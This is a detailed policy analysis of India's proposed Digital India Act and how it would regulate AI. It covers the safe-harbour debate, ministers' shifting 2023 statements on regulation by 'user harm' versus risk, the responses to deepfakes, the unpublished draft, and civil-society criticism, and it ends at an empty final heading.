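# India's Proposed Digital India Act and the Regulation of AI

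## What the Digital India Act was for, and what its 2023 outline said about AI

The Indian government proposed the Digital India Act in 2022 and outlined it in March 2023. The act was to replace the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), India's main law on electronic records, online offences and the liability of online platforms. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) was to draft the new law. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a Minister of State (a junior minister) under the cabinet minister Ashwini Vaishnaw, presented the plan. The proposal covered most of online life, from competition between technology companies to children's use of social media, and included a promise to define and regulate high-risk artificial intelligence. The government never published a draft, so the best evidence of its plans for AI is a set of slides.

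### The IT Act and safe harbour

India adopted the IT Act on 9 June 2000 and brought it into force on 17 October, according to UNODC's *Base de données sur la législation*, a United Nations database of laws. The act began as a law for electronic commerce, giving legal recognition to electronic records, transactions and signatures. Successive governments then added much more to it, including rules on data security, website blocking and the conduct of platforms.

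Section 79 protects intermediaries, which are services that carry or host other people's content or transactions, such as social networks and search engines. It makes them immune from liability for information that third parties put on their services. To qualify, an intermediary must either only provide access to a communication system, or refrain from starting the transmission, choosing its recipients or altering its contents. It must also exercise due diligence and follow the government's rules. As Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026) explains, an intermediary loses the immunity if it helps bring about the unlawful act, or if it leaves unlawful material up after a court order or a government notice. Lawyers call this conditional immunity safe harbour.

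If a user posts a defamatory video, the user can be sued at once, but a platform that has met its duties can be sued only if it ignores an order to take the video down. A complaint from the person defamed generally does not count as such an order. Raj, in *India May Scrap Safe Harbour for Social Media Platforms*, describes a 2015 judgment in which the Supreme Court required platforms to remove content only after a court order or government notification, so that they would not have to decide for themselves what is legal.

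The original act protected only internet providers and other network services, according to *Part IV*, a guide to the Indian law on intermediaries. In December 2004 police arrested Avnish Bajaj, the founder of the auction site Baazee.com, because a user had offered a notorious video clip for sale there. Baazee had already removed the listing, and Bajaj had gone to Delhi to help the investigation. Scroll.in treats the arrest as a turning point in Indian internet policy. Parliament extended section 79's protection to other kinds of intermediary in 2008.

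### Why the government wanted a new law

Chandrasekhar's public argument was that the existing law was too old. "22 years in the internet age is like three centuries, five centuries," the minister said in March 2022, in a remark that Save Our Privacy's *Many mysteries of 'Digital India Bill'* reproduces. MeitY later supported this argument with figures showing that 5.5 million Indians were online in 2000 and 850 million in 2023. The second figure may be too high, since another MeitY presentation, on the Department of Legal Affairs website, gives about 760 million. By either count, the online population had grown more than a hundredfold.

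MeitY also argued that the internet had changed in kind since 2000. It said that there was one type of intermediary then, and the harms to worry about were hacking and other familiar cybercrime. By 2023 there were online shops, streaming services, social networks and games, along with what MeitY called user harm, such as doxxing (publishing someone's private details), cyberstalking and catfishing (luring people with a false identity). The government also wanted growth and had set a target of a trillion-dollar digital economy by 2025–26.

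A legal reason for replacing the IT Act got less attention. Ministries in India can issue binding rules only within the limits of an act of Parliament, and the IT Act was so limited in scope that the government had at times struggled to issue rules for the internet, according to an Indian Express explainer reprinted in KSG India's *Today's Editorial*. This helps to explain why the replacement was to be broad in subject and thin in detail.

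### The presentation of 9 March 2023

Chandrasekhar presented the plan in Bengaluru on 9 March 2023 to company representatives, lawyers and consumer groups. Scroll.in's *The proposed Digital India Bill may change the internet* called it the first official communication on the bill. MeitY released the slides the next day, according to Inc42's *Digital India Act*. The slides, *Proposed Digital India Act, 2023* (2023), are the only official text that lays out what the act would contain. Notes by two law firms, Khaitan & Co (2023) and, for Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan, Avasarala and Phillips (2023), in *Digital India Act*, give the file's address on the ministry's website, and the technology company TCS hosts a copy. Two years later, Mandal and Rishikaa (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, a guide for practising lawyers, still cited only the slides for the act's plans on high-risk AI.

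The slides include an index of the future act in ten parts. The first five are a preamble, a statement of principles, and parts on digital government, the open internet, and online safety and trust, which includes user harm. The sixth part covers intermediaries, the seventh accountability, and the eighth the regulatory framework. The ninth covers emerging technologies, their risks and the "guard rails" around them, and the tenth covers any remaining matters.

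The outline has no separate part on AI. The ninth part fits it best, because "guard rails" was the minister's usual term for limits on harmful uses of a technology. However, no slide describes what that part would contain. MeitY scattered its proposals on AI among slides on the open internet, online safety, accountability and intermediaries.

MeitY proposed a "principles & rule-based approach", in which Parliament would enact governing principles and the government would fill in the details with rules it could "rapidly create, modify, and enforce". This would suit a fast-moving technology like AI. If a new kind of AI system turned out to be dangerous, the ministry could add it to a list within months, without waiting for Parliament to amend the act.

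Critics saw the same feature as the main danger. Prateek Waghre, then policy director of the Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), a digital-rights organisation, told Scroll.in that two other recent bills, on telecoms and personal data, had already left wide discretion to the executive, and that he expected this one to do the same. Such rules do not get the debate that a bill receives. The IT Act's 2021 rules for intermediaries were by then before the Supreme Court, partly on the ground that the executive had legislated where Parliament should have. The Leaflet's *Digital India Bill promises much, but concerns of executive overreach remain* raised a similar worry. The design also meant that the questions that matter most to AI developers, such as which systems count as high-risk, could have stayed open even after Parliament passed the act.

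### Where AI appears in the slides

The outline's main item on AI comes under online safety and trust. It calls for "Definition and Regulation of hi-risk AI systems" through a "legal, institutional quality testing framework". This seems to mean that the government would decide which AI systems could do serious damage, and some institution would test them. The same bullet point also lists algorithmic accountability, which usually means that an organisation must answer for its software's decisions. Other items are an examination of AI in ad-targeting and content moderation, and checks for security flaws, including "zero-day" flaws that attackers can exploit before the maker knows of them. One task of the framework was "to examine regulatory models", which suggests that MeitY had not yet picked one.

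Lawyers read this bullet very differently, and nobody had a draft of the Act to settle which reading was right. Khaitan & Co expected "rigorous requirements" on both the development and the deployment of AI, and pointed to its use in healthcare, banking and aviation. The slides don't mention those sectors, and the only uses of AI in the bullet are advertising and moderation, which are activities of online platforms. Avasarala and Phillips listed content moderation among the methods for regulating high-risk AI, though the wording makes more sense if moderation by AI was one of the things to examine.

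MeitY also proposed a set of digital user rights, including a right against discrimination and "rights against automated decision making". If a program rejected someone's loan application, that person might have used such a right to demand a human decision, or at least an explanation. The slides do not specify which. A bank could provide explanations and keep its automated system, but a right to refuse automated decisions could force it to keep staff to decide on loans.

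The outline lists "algorithmic transparency and periodic risk assessments by digital entities" under accountability. Companies would have had to disclose something about how their ranking or decision software works, and periodically assess what harm it might do. These duties would have covered AI inside a social network or a shopping site whether or not the system counted as high-risk. The same slide calls for ethical use of AI-based tools "to protect rights or choices of users", which could mean limiting the use of AI or using AI to protect people.

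An annexure lists the faults of the IT Act, including its lack of adequate provision for assessing high-risk automated decision-making systems. This is the closest MeitY came to giving a reason for the high-risk item. The wording also extends the subject slightly beyond AI, because a simple scoring formula can make automated decisions without being AI in any strong sense.

Elsewhere the outline presents AI as something to encourage. Under the slide on the open internet, the act would "safeguard innovation" in AI and machine learning, alongside robotics, blockchain, quantum computing, language translation and virtual reality. It is unclear what a legal safeguard for innovation would involve. It might have meant lighter compliance for startups, which the same slide promises in general terms. Avasarala and Phillips wondered whether it would extend to standards for anonymising data so that developers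 could train models on it, but found no answer.

The slide about intermediaries lists AI as a type of intermediary, alongside online shops, search engines, games, streaming services and telecom companies, and says each class needs separate rules. An AI service would then have had its own rulebook. The classification is odd because an intermediary handles other people's content, while a chatbot composes its own answers. It is hard to see how a chatbot could meet section 79's condition that it not alter what it transmits. The government later gave a more careful answer. ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026) reported that Jitin Prasada, by then Minister of State at MeitY, told Parliament in July 2026 that an AI service's status as an intermediary depends on what the service is and does.

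### Whether safe harbour should survive

At the foot of the slide that classed AI as an intermediary, MeitY asked whether there should be safe harbour "at all". Chandrasekhar also questioned safe harbour in Bengaluru. The minister said the protection was based on platforms having "absolutely no power or control" over what their users created. *Centre relooks at 'safe harbour' provision for internet intermediaries in digital era* (Lokmat Times, 2023) quotes the minister as asking, "But in this day and age, is that really necessary?" The Hindu reported the other half of the argument, that platforms had "morphed" into many functionally different types, which needed different guardrails.

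This argument has some merit, because a service that decides which posts a million people see has more control than a telephone company. But a service can rank posts without knowing what each one contains. Critics focused on what platforms would do if they became liable for everything. Namrata Maheshwari of the digital-rights group Access Now told Scroll.in that companies would probably over-censor and people would censor themselves. Bar and Bench's *Safe harbour exemptions available to intermediaries* argued that some intermediaries, especially online marketplaces, cannot function without safe harbour. Scroll.in's *Centre is reviewing 'safe harbour' protections under Digital India Bill* reported Waghre's objection that India needed some agreement on what the harms were before deciding who deserves safe harbour.

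MeitY did not answer its own question about safe harbour in 2023. Khaitan & Co expected safe harbour to continue on condition that each class of intermediary met its own obligations. Avasarala and Phillips thought it might cover only telecom companies, internet providers and hosting services. Digital Watch's *Indian government proposes stricter rules for internet companies' legal protections* described an unreleased preliminary version of the bill that would have replaced the default exemption with a "case-to-case" one.

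The idea of limiting safe harbour outlasted the bill. In November 2026 a senior official told Business Standard that a platform which ranks or suppresses posts by algorithm is "no longer just a pipeline" and that its blanket protection needed another look. The ministry was considering keeping safe harbour only for internet providers, telecom operators and peer-to-peer messaging, according to Free Press Journal's *Clash With Big Tech*, which drew on The Indian Express. Avasarala and Phillips had guessed something close to this three years earlier. Officials described the talks as preliminary, and the change would require an amendment to the IT Act. The Supreme Court had suggested a different remedy on 15 October. It called the loss of safe harbour too drastic for routine lapses and too weak against persistent offenders, and asked for proportionate penalties such as fines, with loss of the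 protection as a last resort.

### What the outline left out

Despite these mentions, the slides lack most of what a regime for AI would need. They refer to a future definition of high-risk AI but do not include one. They also contain no test for classifying systems, whether by the sector that uses them, the number of people affected or the severity of a possible injury. The transparency and risk-assessment duties apply to "digital entities", and no duty applies specifically to developers, so a company that trained a model and sold it to others could not have told from the slides whether it had any obligations. Penalties under the act as a whole were to be "deterrent, effective, proportionate and dissuasive", but the slides set no amounts and include no offence specific to AI.

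MeitY also did not name a regulator. It wanted an "appropriate government structure" and a dedicated inquiry agency. Lawyers who attended the event wrote on Mondaq that the ministry had not settled on a design, favoured light-touch regulation, and meant to leave emerging technologies to each sector's regulator. If so, the banking regulator might have been mainly responsible for overseeing banks' AI, which does not fit easily with a single testing framework for high-risk systems.

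MeitY's early outline was more specific about spy-camera glasses than about AI. Directly below the item on high-risk AI, a single bullet point proposed a complete, if crude, regulatory scheme for the glasses and similar devices: stringent regulation before they reached the market, identity checks on buyers and criminal sanctions. The ministry evidently did not yet know what it wanted to do about AI. It was still behind on the question in December 2026, when Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that a paper Vaishnaw had promised within a month on 8 October was late.

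The slides also propose both promoting and controlling AI, without indicating which should take priority when the two conflict. Pre-market testing of a medical AI system, for example, would protect patients but slow down the startup that built it. The government continued to describe the act in both terms. Digital India (2024), an official site, describes it as protecting citizens' rights "while ensuring an enabling environment for innovation and growth". A minister could later cite the presentation to support either strict rules for AI or leaving it alone.

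## Regulating AI "through the prism of user harm": the statements of 2023

On 5 April 2023, less than four weeks after the Bengaluru presentation, Vaishnaw told Parliament in a written answer that the government was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of artificial intelligence", according to Deccan Herald's *Govt not considering to regulate AI growth*. He was replying to Shyam Singh Yadav, a member of the Lok Sabha (the lower house), who had asked whether the government would take steps to regulate AI, as Inc42's *Despite Concerns And Risks, No Plans To Regulate AI* reported.

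CIO Insider India's *The Government is not Considering any Law to Regulate the Growth* quotes the risks of AI that Vaishnaw listed in his answer: biased decisions, privacy violations, lack of transparency, and doubt about who is responsible when AI causes harm. To deal with these, the minister relied on government agencies' efforts to standardise good practice and on papers about responsible AI from NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank.

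The word "growth" probably reflects that week's debate. Sridhar Vembu, head of the software company Zoho, had just asked the government to regulate AI immediately, warning that millions of jobs were at risk. Other critics wanted a pause on all systems stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Vaishnaw was refusing to slow AI down, but it is harder to tell from one sentence whether he was also refusing rules on particular harmful uses.

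### Guardrails in Mumbai, a threat in Delhi

Chandrasekhar spoke at more length in Mumbai on 23 May, at the second public consultation on the Digital India Act, which about 300 people attended, most of them online. *Digital India Act to curb high-risk AI, enable startup innovation* (2023), an IANS report published by OrissaPOST, quoted him as saying, "We are not going to regulate AI but we will create guardrails." The report added that there would be no separate legislation, but part of the act would deal with high-risk AI and deepfakes. Financial Express (2023) quoted him as saying at the same event, "We intend to regulate AI through the prism of user harm."

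Chandrasekhar's other remarks that day help clarify the two quotations, which appear to contradict each other. Businessworld reported that he was not a "big fan" of regulating emerging technologies and would ban nothing in the innovation space unless it was linked with user harm. The act would mark out no-go areas and leave the rest alone. So "regulate" seems to mean controlling the technology itself in the first quotation and controlling what people and companies do with it in the second. Chandrasekhar also assured startups that the government did not intend to make things difficult for them.

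Chandrasekhar's tone was harsher on 9 June, at a press conference in Delhi on the government's nine years in office. He repeated the phrase about the prism of user harm and called it a "new philosophy" that began in 2014 and meant protecting "digital nagriks" (digital citizens). Jose (2023), in *India Will Regulate AI, Says MoS Rajeev Chandrasekhar*, quoted him as saying that AI would either mitigate user harm "or they will not be allowed to operate". PSU Watch's *Govt will regulate AI, other tech from perspective of harm* has him aiming the same warning at platforms. The difference matters because a company can develop an AI model without running a platform. Business Today's *Will regulate AI, says MoS IT Rajeev Chandrasekhar on Digital India Bill* (2023) connected the promise to regulate AI with the planned act.

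Chandrasekhar was less worried about jobs. The minister said AI would not threaten them in the next few years, though it might after five to seven. Unemployment would also have fit poorly with an approach based on user harm, because a clerk replaced by software is seriously harmed, but not as a user of that software.

### Bletchley and the deepfake scare

On 1 November Chandrasekhar addressed the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, where India and 27 other countries signed a declaration on assessing AI's risks. He said governments had learned from social media that "by allowing innovation to get ahead of regulation, we open ourselves to" toxicity, misinformation and weaponisation. The fullest version of the speech, in ThePrint's *India looks at AI with prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability* (2023), also includes a call for more accountability for user harm, whether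 AI or the wider internet caused it. IndiaAI (2023), the government's AI portal, reported similar language about "accountability for platforms" on the summit's second day.

Chandrasekhar did not present this as a change, although it differed greatly from his earlier statement that he was not a big fan of regulation. Two days later, he said the government had begun setting out its technology policy principles about two years before, and listed openness, safety, trust and accountability, according to The Morung Express' *After UK, India summit to pave the way for global framework*.

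Deepfakes then made the question urgent. A manipulated video of the actor Rashmika Mandanna spread on social media early in November, and other celebrities were soon targeted too. Chandrasekhar first responded that the law already covered deepfakes because platforms had to remove such content within 36 hours of a complaint, as Storyboard18's *Rajeev Chandrasekhar* (2023) reported on 8 November.

Vaishnaw went further on 23 November, when he met social media companies and AI academics and then called deepfakes "a new threat to democracy". He promised a "separate regulation", with drafting to begin that day, according to Rediff (2023). The measures under consideration included watermarks on AI-generated content and tools to detect deepfakes, along with rules on biased data and market concentration, which have little to do with deepfakes. He said the regulation could be an amendment, new rules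 or a new law, according to Firstpost's *A new threat to democracy*. Asia News Network's *New regulation to tackle deepfake soon, platforms to be held accountable* (2023) reports that creators as well as platforms would be accountable.

The next day Chandrasekhar again said that existing rules could cover deepfakes, and gave platforms seven days to align their policies with those rules. The Tribune's *Centre gives 7-day deadline to social media platforms to address deepfakes* reports that the deadline for removing content after a user's complaint was now 24 hours. Within three weeks, two ministers had expressed different views on whether new rules were necessary, and platforms had been given two different removal deadlines.

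In December Chandrasekhar told a conference in Bengaluru that "we must move away from light touch regulation" and that the time for self-regulation had long passed. The minister also complained that the safety debate had overcorrected and was making AI look like a menace, according to Storyboard18's *Rajeev Chandrasekhar, MoS IT, cautions against creating a narrative that demonises AI*.

In a Lok Sabha answer on 6 December, published as the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Problems Arising by the Use of AI* (2023), Chandrasekhar repeated April's list of ethical risks almost word for word but left out the sentence about not considering a law. He added that emerging technologies need a framework with "guardrails for ethical & safe use", and that the IT Act and its rules already protect citizens from "user harms". The omission is only mildly suggestive, because the members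 had asked about plans and policies, not about a law.

### How regulation by user harm would work

No minister explained step by step how the user-harm approach would apply to AI. The best available model is the duties that platforms already had, which are described in another parliamentary answer, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Action Against Deepfakes* (2024). Platforms must forbid eleven types of content in their terms of use, including misinformation and impersonation, and remind users of the ban. If a court or the government orders removal, or if the person impersonated complains, the platform must take the content down within a fixed time. Anyone unhappy with the platform's decision can appeal to a government committee. A platform that fails in these duties loses safe harbour and can be prosecuted.

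Apart from the warnings to users, the process starts when someone is harmed or reports being harmed. A complaint of impersonation is enough to start it, unlike a complaint of defamation.

In Mumbai, Chandrasekhar said the act would let sectoral regulators such as the Reserve Bank of India (the central bank) and the Securities and Exchange Board of India (the markets regulator) "create additional safeguards", as NDTV also reported. A bank, for example, would have to follow any safeguards the Reserve Bank added, as well as the general law, while a social network would be subject only to the general law.

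Under a risk-based system, the regulator sorts AI systems by the damage they could do and sets duties for the dangerous ones before anyone deploys them. The European Union's AI Act, for example, has four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024), a paper for the think tank Carnegie India, takes its definition of risk from a group of scientists led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who combine the probability that a harm will occur with its severity. A severe enough failure can therefore justify strict rules even if it is rare or has never happened.

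One legal expert told Mohanty and Sahu that the law should respond to risk rather than harm, since harm has by definition already happened. This is a good objection to waiting for victims, but it goes too far. Removing a fraudulent video after the first complaint can protect everyone who has not yet seen it. Regulators also need records of actual harm to estimate risks, which is why Mohanty and Sahu want India to collect such evidence before it classifies anything.

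### Two illustrations: a deepfake and a refused loan

Suppose a fraudster uses an AI tool to make a video of an actor recommending a fake investment, and posts it on a social network. The tool's only user is the fraudster, who is not harmed. The viewers who lose money are users of the network, but the actor, whose likeness was used without permission, may have no account on either service. Read literally, "user harm" would cover the viewers but not the actor.

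The existing platform rules avoid this result because they let the impersonated person complain and let "users and victims" appeal. The user-harm approach therefore deals quite well with the copy on the network. It does less about harm in the hours before the complaint or about unreported copies elsewhere, and it barely affects the company that made the tool.

Treating that company as an intermediary, as the March slides proposed for AI services, might even help it. In *AI and India's National Interest*, Lee-Makiyama, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues point out that intermediaries get some safe-harbour protection, which AI companies could use to avoid responsibility for what their own systems generate. They doubt that India needs a new deepfake law, though. The IT Act already makes identity theft and cheating by impersonation crimes, and they think India mainly lacks resources for enforcement.

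A risk-based regime could require the toolmaker to add watermarks or block impersonation of real people before release, which might prevent the video altogether. But the same tool can make cartoons and product photographs, so a regulator that looked only at its ordinary purpose might well put it in a low-risk category. Determined fraudsters could also use a modified or foreign tool instead. India would need a complaints system anyway, because testing before release cannot take down a video that is already online.

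The second case is a bank that scores loan applicants with an AI model trained on its past lending. Suppose the model unfairly marks down people from certain districts. If 500,000 people apply in a year and the model wrongly refuses 2% of them, 10,000 people go without a loan. Each of them sees only one refusal, which looks much like any other. The model's users are the bank's staff, and the applicants may not know it exists.

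The user-harm approach is weakest when a bank uses AI to decide on loans. The applicant has no post to report, and the threat of losing safe harbour would not deter a bank that makes its own lending decisions. A minister could stretch "digital nagrik" to cover anyone who applies through a phone app, but applicants would still have to discover the unfairness before they could complain about it. Their protection would therefore depend on whether the Reserve Bank wrote any additional safeguards. The right against automated decision-making in the March slides would have helped these applicants more, because it did not require them to be users of the model.

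Mohanty and Sahu list lending and credit scoring among the applications that regulators generally treat as high-risk. Before a bank deployed a lending model, a tester could compare its decisions across districts and find a pattern that no single applicant could see. Such testing also has gaps. A model can pass its test and become unfair later, as the applicants or the economy change, and checking that a model is fair on average does not help an applicant whose file contains a mistake. Lenders would have to pay for the tests even if their models were harmless.

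When a government department uses AI to assess citizens, they are in much the same position as the loan applicants. In August 2023 Sukanta Majumdar, a member of the Lok Sabha, asked whether the government assessed its own AI systems before deploying them. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology replied in *AI Solution* (2023) that the National Informatics Centre, the state's IT agency, checked whether a model was feasible and whether the data were good enough. The reports were not public. Such checks could catch some causes of bias, but they mainly test whether a model will work, and a model can work as intended and still treat people unfairly.

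Chandrasekhar never had to choose between the user-harm and risk-based approaches, and apparently did not want to. The Mumbai speech that made user harm the test also promised provisions on high-risk AI, which would require sorting systems by risk. Mohanty and Sahu count the IT minister and the ministry's top civil servant among the supporters of a risk-based approach. In February 2026, a document from the Press Information Bureau, the government's publicity office, still combined the two ideas by making "risk of harm" one of the grounds for assigning accountability.

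### Whether the government changed its position

Mehra (2023), in *India Can Afford to Wait and Watch Before Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, argued as early as August that India's position had "swung between extremes". The essay, which EastMojo also published as *Why India can afford to wait and watch before regulating AI* (2023), calls Chandrasekhar's June statement a U-turn from April.

MeitY had included the regulation of high-risk AI in its slides in March, before Vaishnaw's answer in April, and Chandrasekhar had said the same thing in Mumbai in May that he said in June. The dates therefore do not support a change of position in June. If any statement departed from the plan, it was Vaishnaw's.

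Even that statement can be read as consistent with the others. A government can decide against an AI act and still include a part on AI in a broader law, and in Mumbai Chandrasekhar made both points in one sentence. On this reading, the government always meant to leave the technology alone and act against harmful uses, and a senior MeitY official has publicly described the policy in nearly those terms. This fits the statements of May and June well, as it does Chandrasekhar's insistence in November that existing rules covered deepfakes. It fits Vaishnaw's April statement less well. He said the government was not considering "a law", which is consistent with the bill his ministry had presented a month earlier only if he meant a separate law.

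Mohanty and Sahu found that since 2022 the government had "oscillated between a hands-off approach" and a more interventionist one, which had caused some confusion. Drawing partly on seventeen anonymous interviews with officials, executives, lawyers and other specialists, they attribute this to disagreement within the government. MeitY preferred light regulation, but a member of the Prime Minister's Economic Advisory Council published a report calling for "proactive regulatory intervention", and another official complained that MeitY was "not doing enough" about AI's risks.

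This account fits April better, and it also fits the two ministers' different answers on deepfakes in November. But Mohanty and Sahu base it mainly on the contrast between the April answer and the outline of the act, and on a March 2024 advisory that told companies to get permission before deploying certain models. They describe the months in between as a lull, and so leave out some of the best evidence for their view, such as Chandrasekhar's move from disliking regulation in May to rejecting a light-touch approach in December. Disagreement between agencies doesn't explain that shift very well, since one minister made both statements. The audience and the news probably explain more of it. In May Chandrasekhar was reassuring startups, and by December the country had been through a month of deepfake scandals.

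The government was fairly consistent about the form regulation would take, except possibly in April, but much less consistent about how strict the rules should be. It gave examples of "user harm" but no definition, which the IFF wanted it to provide, so the term could fit all of these positions. A developer could not have worked out from the principle alone whether a particular product would be legal.

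## The unpublished draft and its critics, 2022 to 2024

Between April 2022 and June 2023, Chandrasekhar and unnamed officials gave one date after another for publishing a draft of the Digital India Act. MeitY missed them all, and in December 2023 the minister conceded that the act was unlikely to pass before the 2024 general election.

| Date of statement | What officials or the press said | What happened |
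|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | A concept note and proposals "as early as May" | MeitY published neither |
| October 2022 | An act "for discussion at least by early 2023" | In December Chandrasekhar brought the date forward |
| 8 December 2022 | A draft for public consultation by the end of the month | MeitY presented slides in March 2023 instead |
| March 2023 | A draft in April, then 45 to 60 days of consultation | MeitY held a second event on 23 May, still without a draft |
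| 23 May 2023 | A draft in June, with consultations in the first week | On 30 June Chandrasekhar admitted a delay of about a month |
| 27 June 2023 | A draft within 15 days | On 21 July MeitY told Parliament it had published none |
| Undated | An official headline that the draft "is ready, will be out soon" | The headline was still on the government's site in December 2025 |
| 6 December 2023 | "We have the draft ready", but probably no act before the election | MeitY did not publish the draft |

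Save Our Privacy, a campaign site of the IFF, collected the promises of 2022. DT Next's *Digital India Act framework draft by 2023* and OrissaPOST's *Draft Digital India Bill to be available for public consultation by month-end* (2022) reported two of them that year. The April date comes from NDTV, and Taylor Wessing's *Rewriting India's decades-old technology laws in 2023* (2023) later noted that this date had passed without a draft. Inc42's *First Draft Of Digital India Act To Be Released* pointed to a later date, the end of July or early August, before Chandrasekhar promised June.

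In May 2023 the minister told the Mumbai consultation that the draft would come out in June, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Digital India Act's draft bill to be released in June'*. By mid-June the ministry still had not finished a first draft, and he said only that officials would complete one by the end of the month, according to The Economic Times' *First draft of Digital India Bill to be completed by month end* (2023).

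Officials gave different reasons for the delay. Business Standard's *Centre to release draft Digital India Bill for consultation* (2023) reports that an unnamed senior official promised a draft within 15 days and blamed the delay on fresh consultations with experts on fact-checking and misinformation. Three days later, Chandrasekhar blamed "a number of other responsibilities that came up", according to Telecom Live's *Digital India Act draft will come up 'very soon'*. When reporters pressed him for a date, he said consultation and consensus were as important as timelines.

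He also gave consultation as his reason in December. Rediff's *Digital India Act won't be in place before 2024 election* (2023) quotes him as saying that the prime minister wanted every digital law "to be extensively consulted" and that too little time remained. This explains why Parliament would not pass the act before the election, but not why MeitY kept the draft to itself, since publishing it would have started the consultation he said was necessary. Publishing it would also have given opponents a text to attack during a campaign, which may have mattered, though no official said so.

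### The Internet Freedom Foundation's case

The IFF set out its objections early in 2023, before the Bengaluru presentation. It complained that the public knew the scope of the act only from press reports, most of which quoted unnamed MeitY officials, so nobody could hold the ministry to what they said. The scope also kept growing. In July 2022 a news report mentioned AI only as an item in a list with blockchain, deliberate misinformation and doxxing. By the end of the year other reports had added the metaverse, quantum computing, fact-checking portals and streaming services, and in January 2023 the list grew to include online gaming, catfishing and gaslighting.

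IT for Change's *Scoping a new law for India's digital economy* (2023), the agenda for an April 2023 roundtable, also describes almost a year of news reports from official and unofficial sources before the ministry formally announced anything.

The IFF's second complaint was that MeitY had named many user harms without defining the term or showing evidence of how it had assessed them. According to a news report, the ministry had internally circulated a discussion paper on user harm, security and child safety, but the public could not read it. The IFF feared that one law for so many problems would lose the nuance each of them needs. This seems right. Gaslighting is psychological manipulation, usually by someone the victim knows, while identity theft is already a crime, and a rule written for one would do little about the other.

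After the Bengaluru event, Tejasi Panjiar and Prateek Waghre of the IFF took up the argument in Frontline, an Indian news magazine. They put "public" in quotation marks when they described the consultation, because MeitY had released neither a draft nor a white paper. Readers had to infer the act's contents from what officials said and did. Panjiar and Waghre accepted that online harms had become more complex, but doubted that regulation, content moderation and penalties were the only remedies. They also asked how the government would weigh the internet's harms against its benefits, and warned that the act could overlap with the work of finance and e-commerce regulators.

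Apar Gupta, then the IFF's executive director, said more bluntly in NDTV's *Need More Deliberations On Digital India Act Objectives* (2023) that the act was "trying to do a lot of things at the same time". *Parliamentarians' Guide to Digital Rights in India* (Panjiar and Jaiswal, 2023), a briefing the IFF published for members of Parliament that July, mentions criticism that the consultations lacked coherence. Its source for this criticism is a talk by Gupta, so the briefing is not independent support.

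### What the IFF asked for

The IFF wanted MeitY to begin with one or more white papers, drawing on independent experts. These would identify the harms that concerned the government, give the results of any cost-benefit analysis, and state the ministry's position on each option it had considered. MeitY would then follow the Pre-Legislative Consultation Policy. Under that policy, which the government adopted on 5 February 2014, ministries publish draft laws for public comment, normally for at least 30 days. The IFF also asked the ministry to publish the comments it received and to allow counter-comments, which would let a consumer group, for example, dispute a company's claim that testing its AI models would cost too much.

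Two of MeitY's other consultations help explain these requests. The ministry did publish a draft data protection bill in November 2022, but did not disclose the responses it received. In April 2023 it allowed only 15 days for comments on draft rules about Aadhaar, the national identity system, according to Panjiar and Jaiswal's dates.

The IFF compared the history of two foreign laws with India's in a table, writing "Maybe 30 days (?)" in the column for India. The British government published a white paper on online harms in April 2019, took comments until July, and replied in full in December 2020. It released a draft Online Safety Bill in May 2021 with an impact assessment and a memorandum on the powers it would delegate to ministers. A joint committee of both houses reported on the draft that December, and a Commons committee later considered the bill over 17 sittings. The European Commission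 consulted on its Digital Services Act from June to September 2020, proposed a text in December, and took feedback until the end of March 2021. The law entered into force in November 2022.

The comparison is slightly unfair because it sets one finished law and one well-advanced bill against a project that had hardly begun. The IFF also conceded that both foreign laws had faults. Part of the comparison favours MeitY, since the British and European authorities had also started consulting before they had a bill. But the British government first put its reasoning in writing, and both later opened a text to scrutiny. MeitY presented only slides and never opened a text to scrutiny.

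### MediaNama's conference and generative AI

On 19 May 2023, four days before the Mumbai consultation, the technology-policy publication MediaNama held a conference in Delhi on what the act should contain. MediaNama's *Event Report* (2023) summarises the views of speakers and participants. MediaNama's own commentary went little further than calling Chandrasekhar's question about whether India needed safe harbour "important and provocative". Google, Salesforce and Mozilla supported the event, and the IFF was a community partner.

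The participants wanted to keep safe harbour, and the summary includes the view that generative AI should have it "for now" because its output is merely based on information available to it. This argument is weak because, if a chatbot invents a criminal record for a real person, none of the people whose text it was trained on made the accusation. A better argument would be that a developer cannot check every answer in advance, though that might justify a lighter duty just as well as immunity.

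Participants also objected to *ex-ante* rules, which impose duties before any harm occurs. They thought such rules treat every business as identical, and wanted thorough market research and evidence first. But they did want platforms to disclose the principles behind their recommendation systems. MediaNama's *MarketsNama 2023* (2023), a list of its coverage, presents safe harbour for generative AI as an open question.

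### Executive rules and "legal but harmful" content

Chandrasekhar told the consultations that he wanted the government to respond to new problems through regulations and avoid the "painful process" of legislating every time. The Leaflet, an Indian legal publication, accepted that it is normal to leave details to ministers, since Parliament lacks the time and expertise to settle every technical point, but was concerned about how much the act itself would specify. For example, an act that limited high-risk AI to systems that decide on credit, jobs or medical treatment could have left only the testing methods to MeitY.

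The Leaflet pointed out that the government had twice recently made controversial changes to the IT Act's rules. When MeitY amended the 2021 rules for intermediaries in April 2023, Panjiar and Jaiswal write, it had not yet laid those rules before the Lok Sabha, which procedure required it to do within 15 sitting days. If so, the ministry was asking for wider powers to make rules when it had already neglected a fairly modest parliamentary check.

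Index on Censorship's *Looking forward* (2024) discussed a different remark by Chandrasekhar, who had said at one of the consultations that the idea of the act was that "what is currently legal but harmful is made illegal and harmful". Index, a free-expression organisation, replied that the slides covered a wide range of harms, from catfishing to the "weaponisation of disinformation in the name of free speech", and that each would need its own response. Without a draft, nobody could know which harms the act would include, and people had speculated instead. Index also cited Washington Post figures showing that the government's annual requests to take down posts and accounts rose from 471 in 2014 to 6,775 in 2022.

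The minister's aim is less alarming in itself than Index suggests. Every new offence outlaws something that used to be legal, and there is a reasonable case for outlawing doxxing. The danger depends on how the law defines "harmful". A deepfake that sells a fake investment is already criminal, so a law against "legal but harmful" material would add little there. It would matter more for an AI-made satire of a minister, which may be lawful now but the minister might well consider harmful.

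### The government's reply

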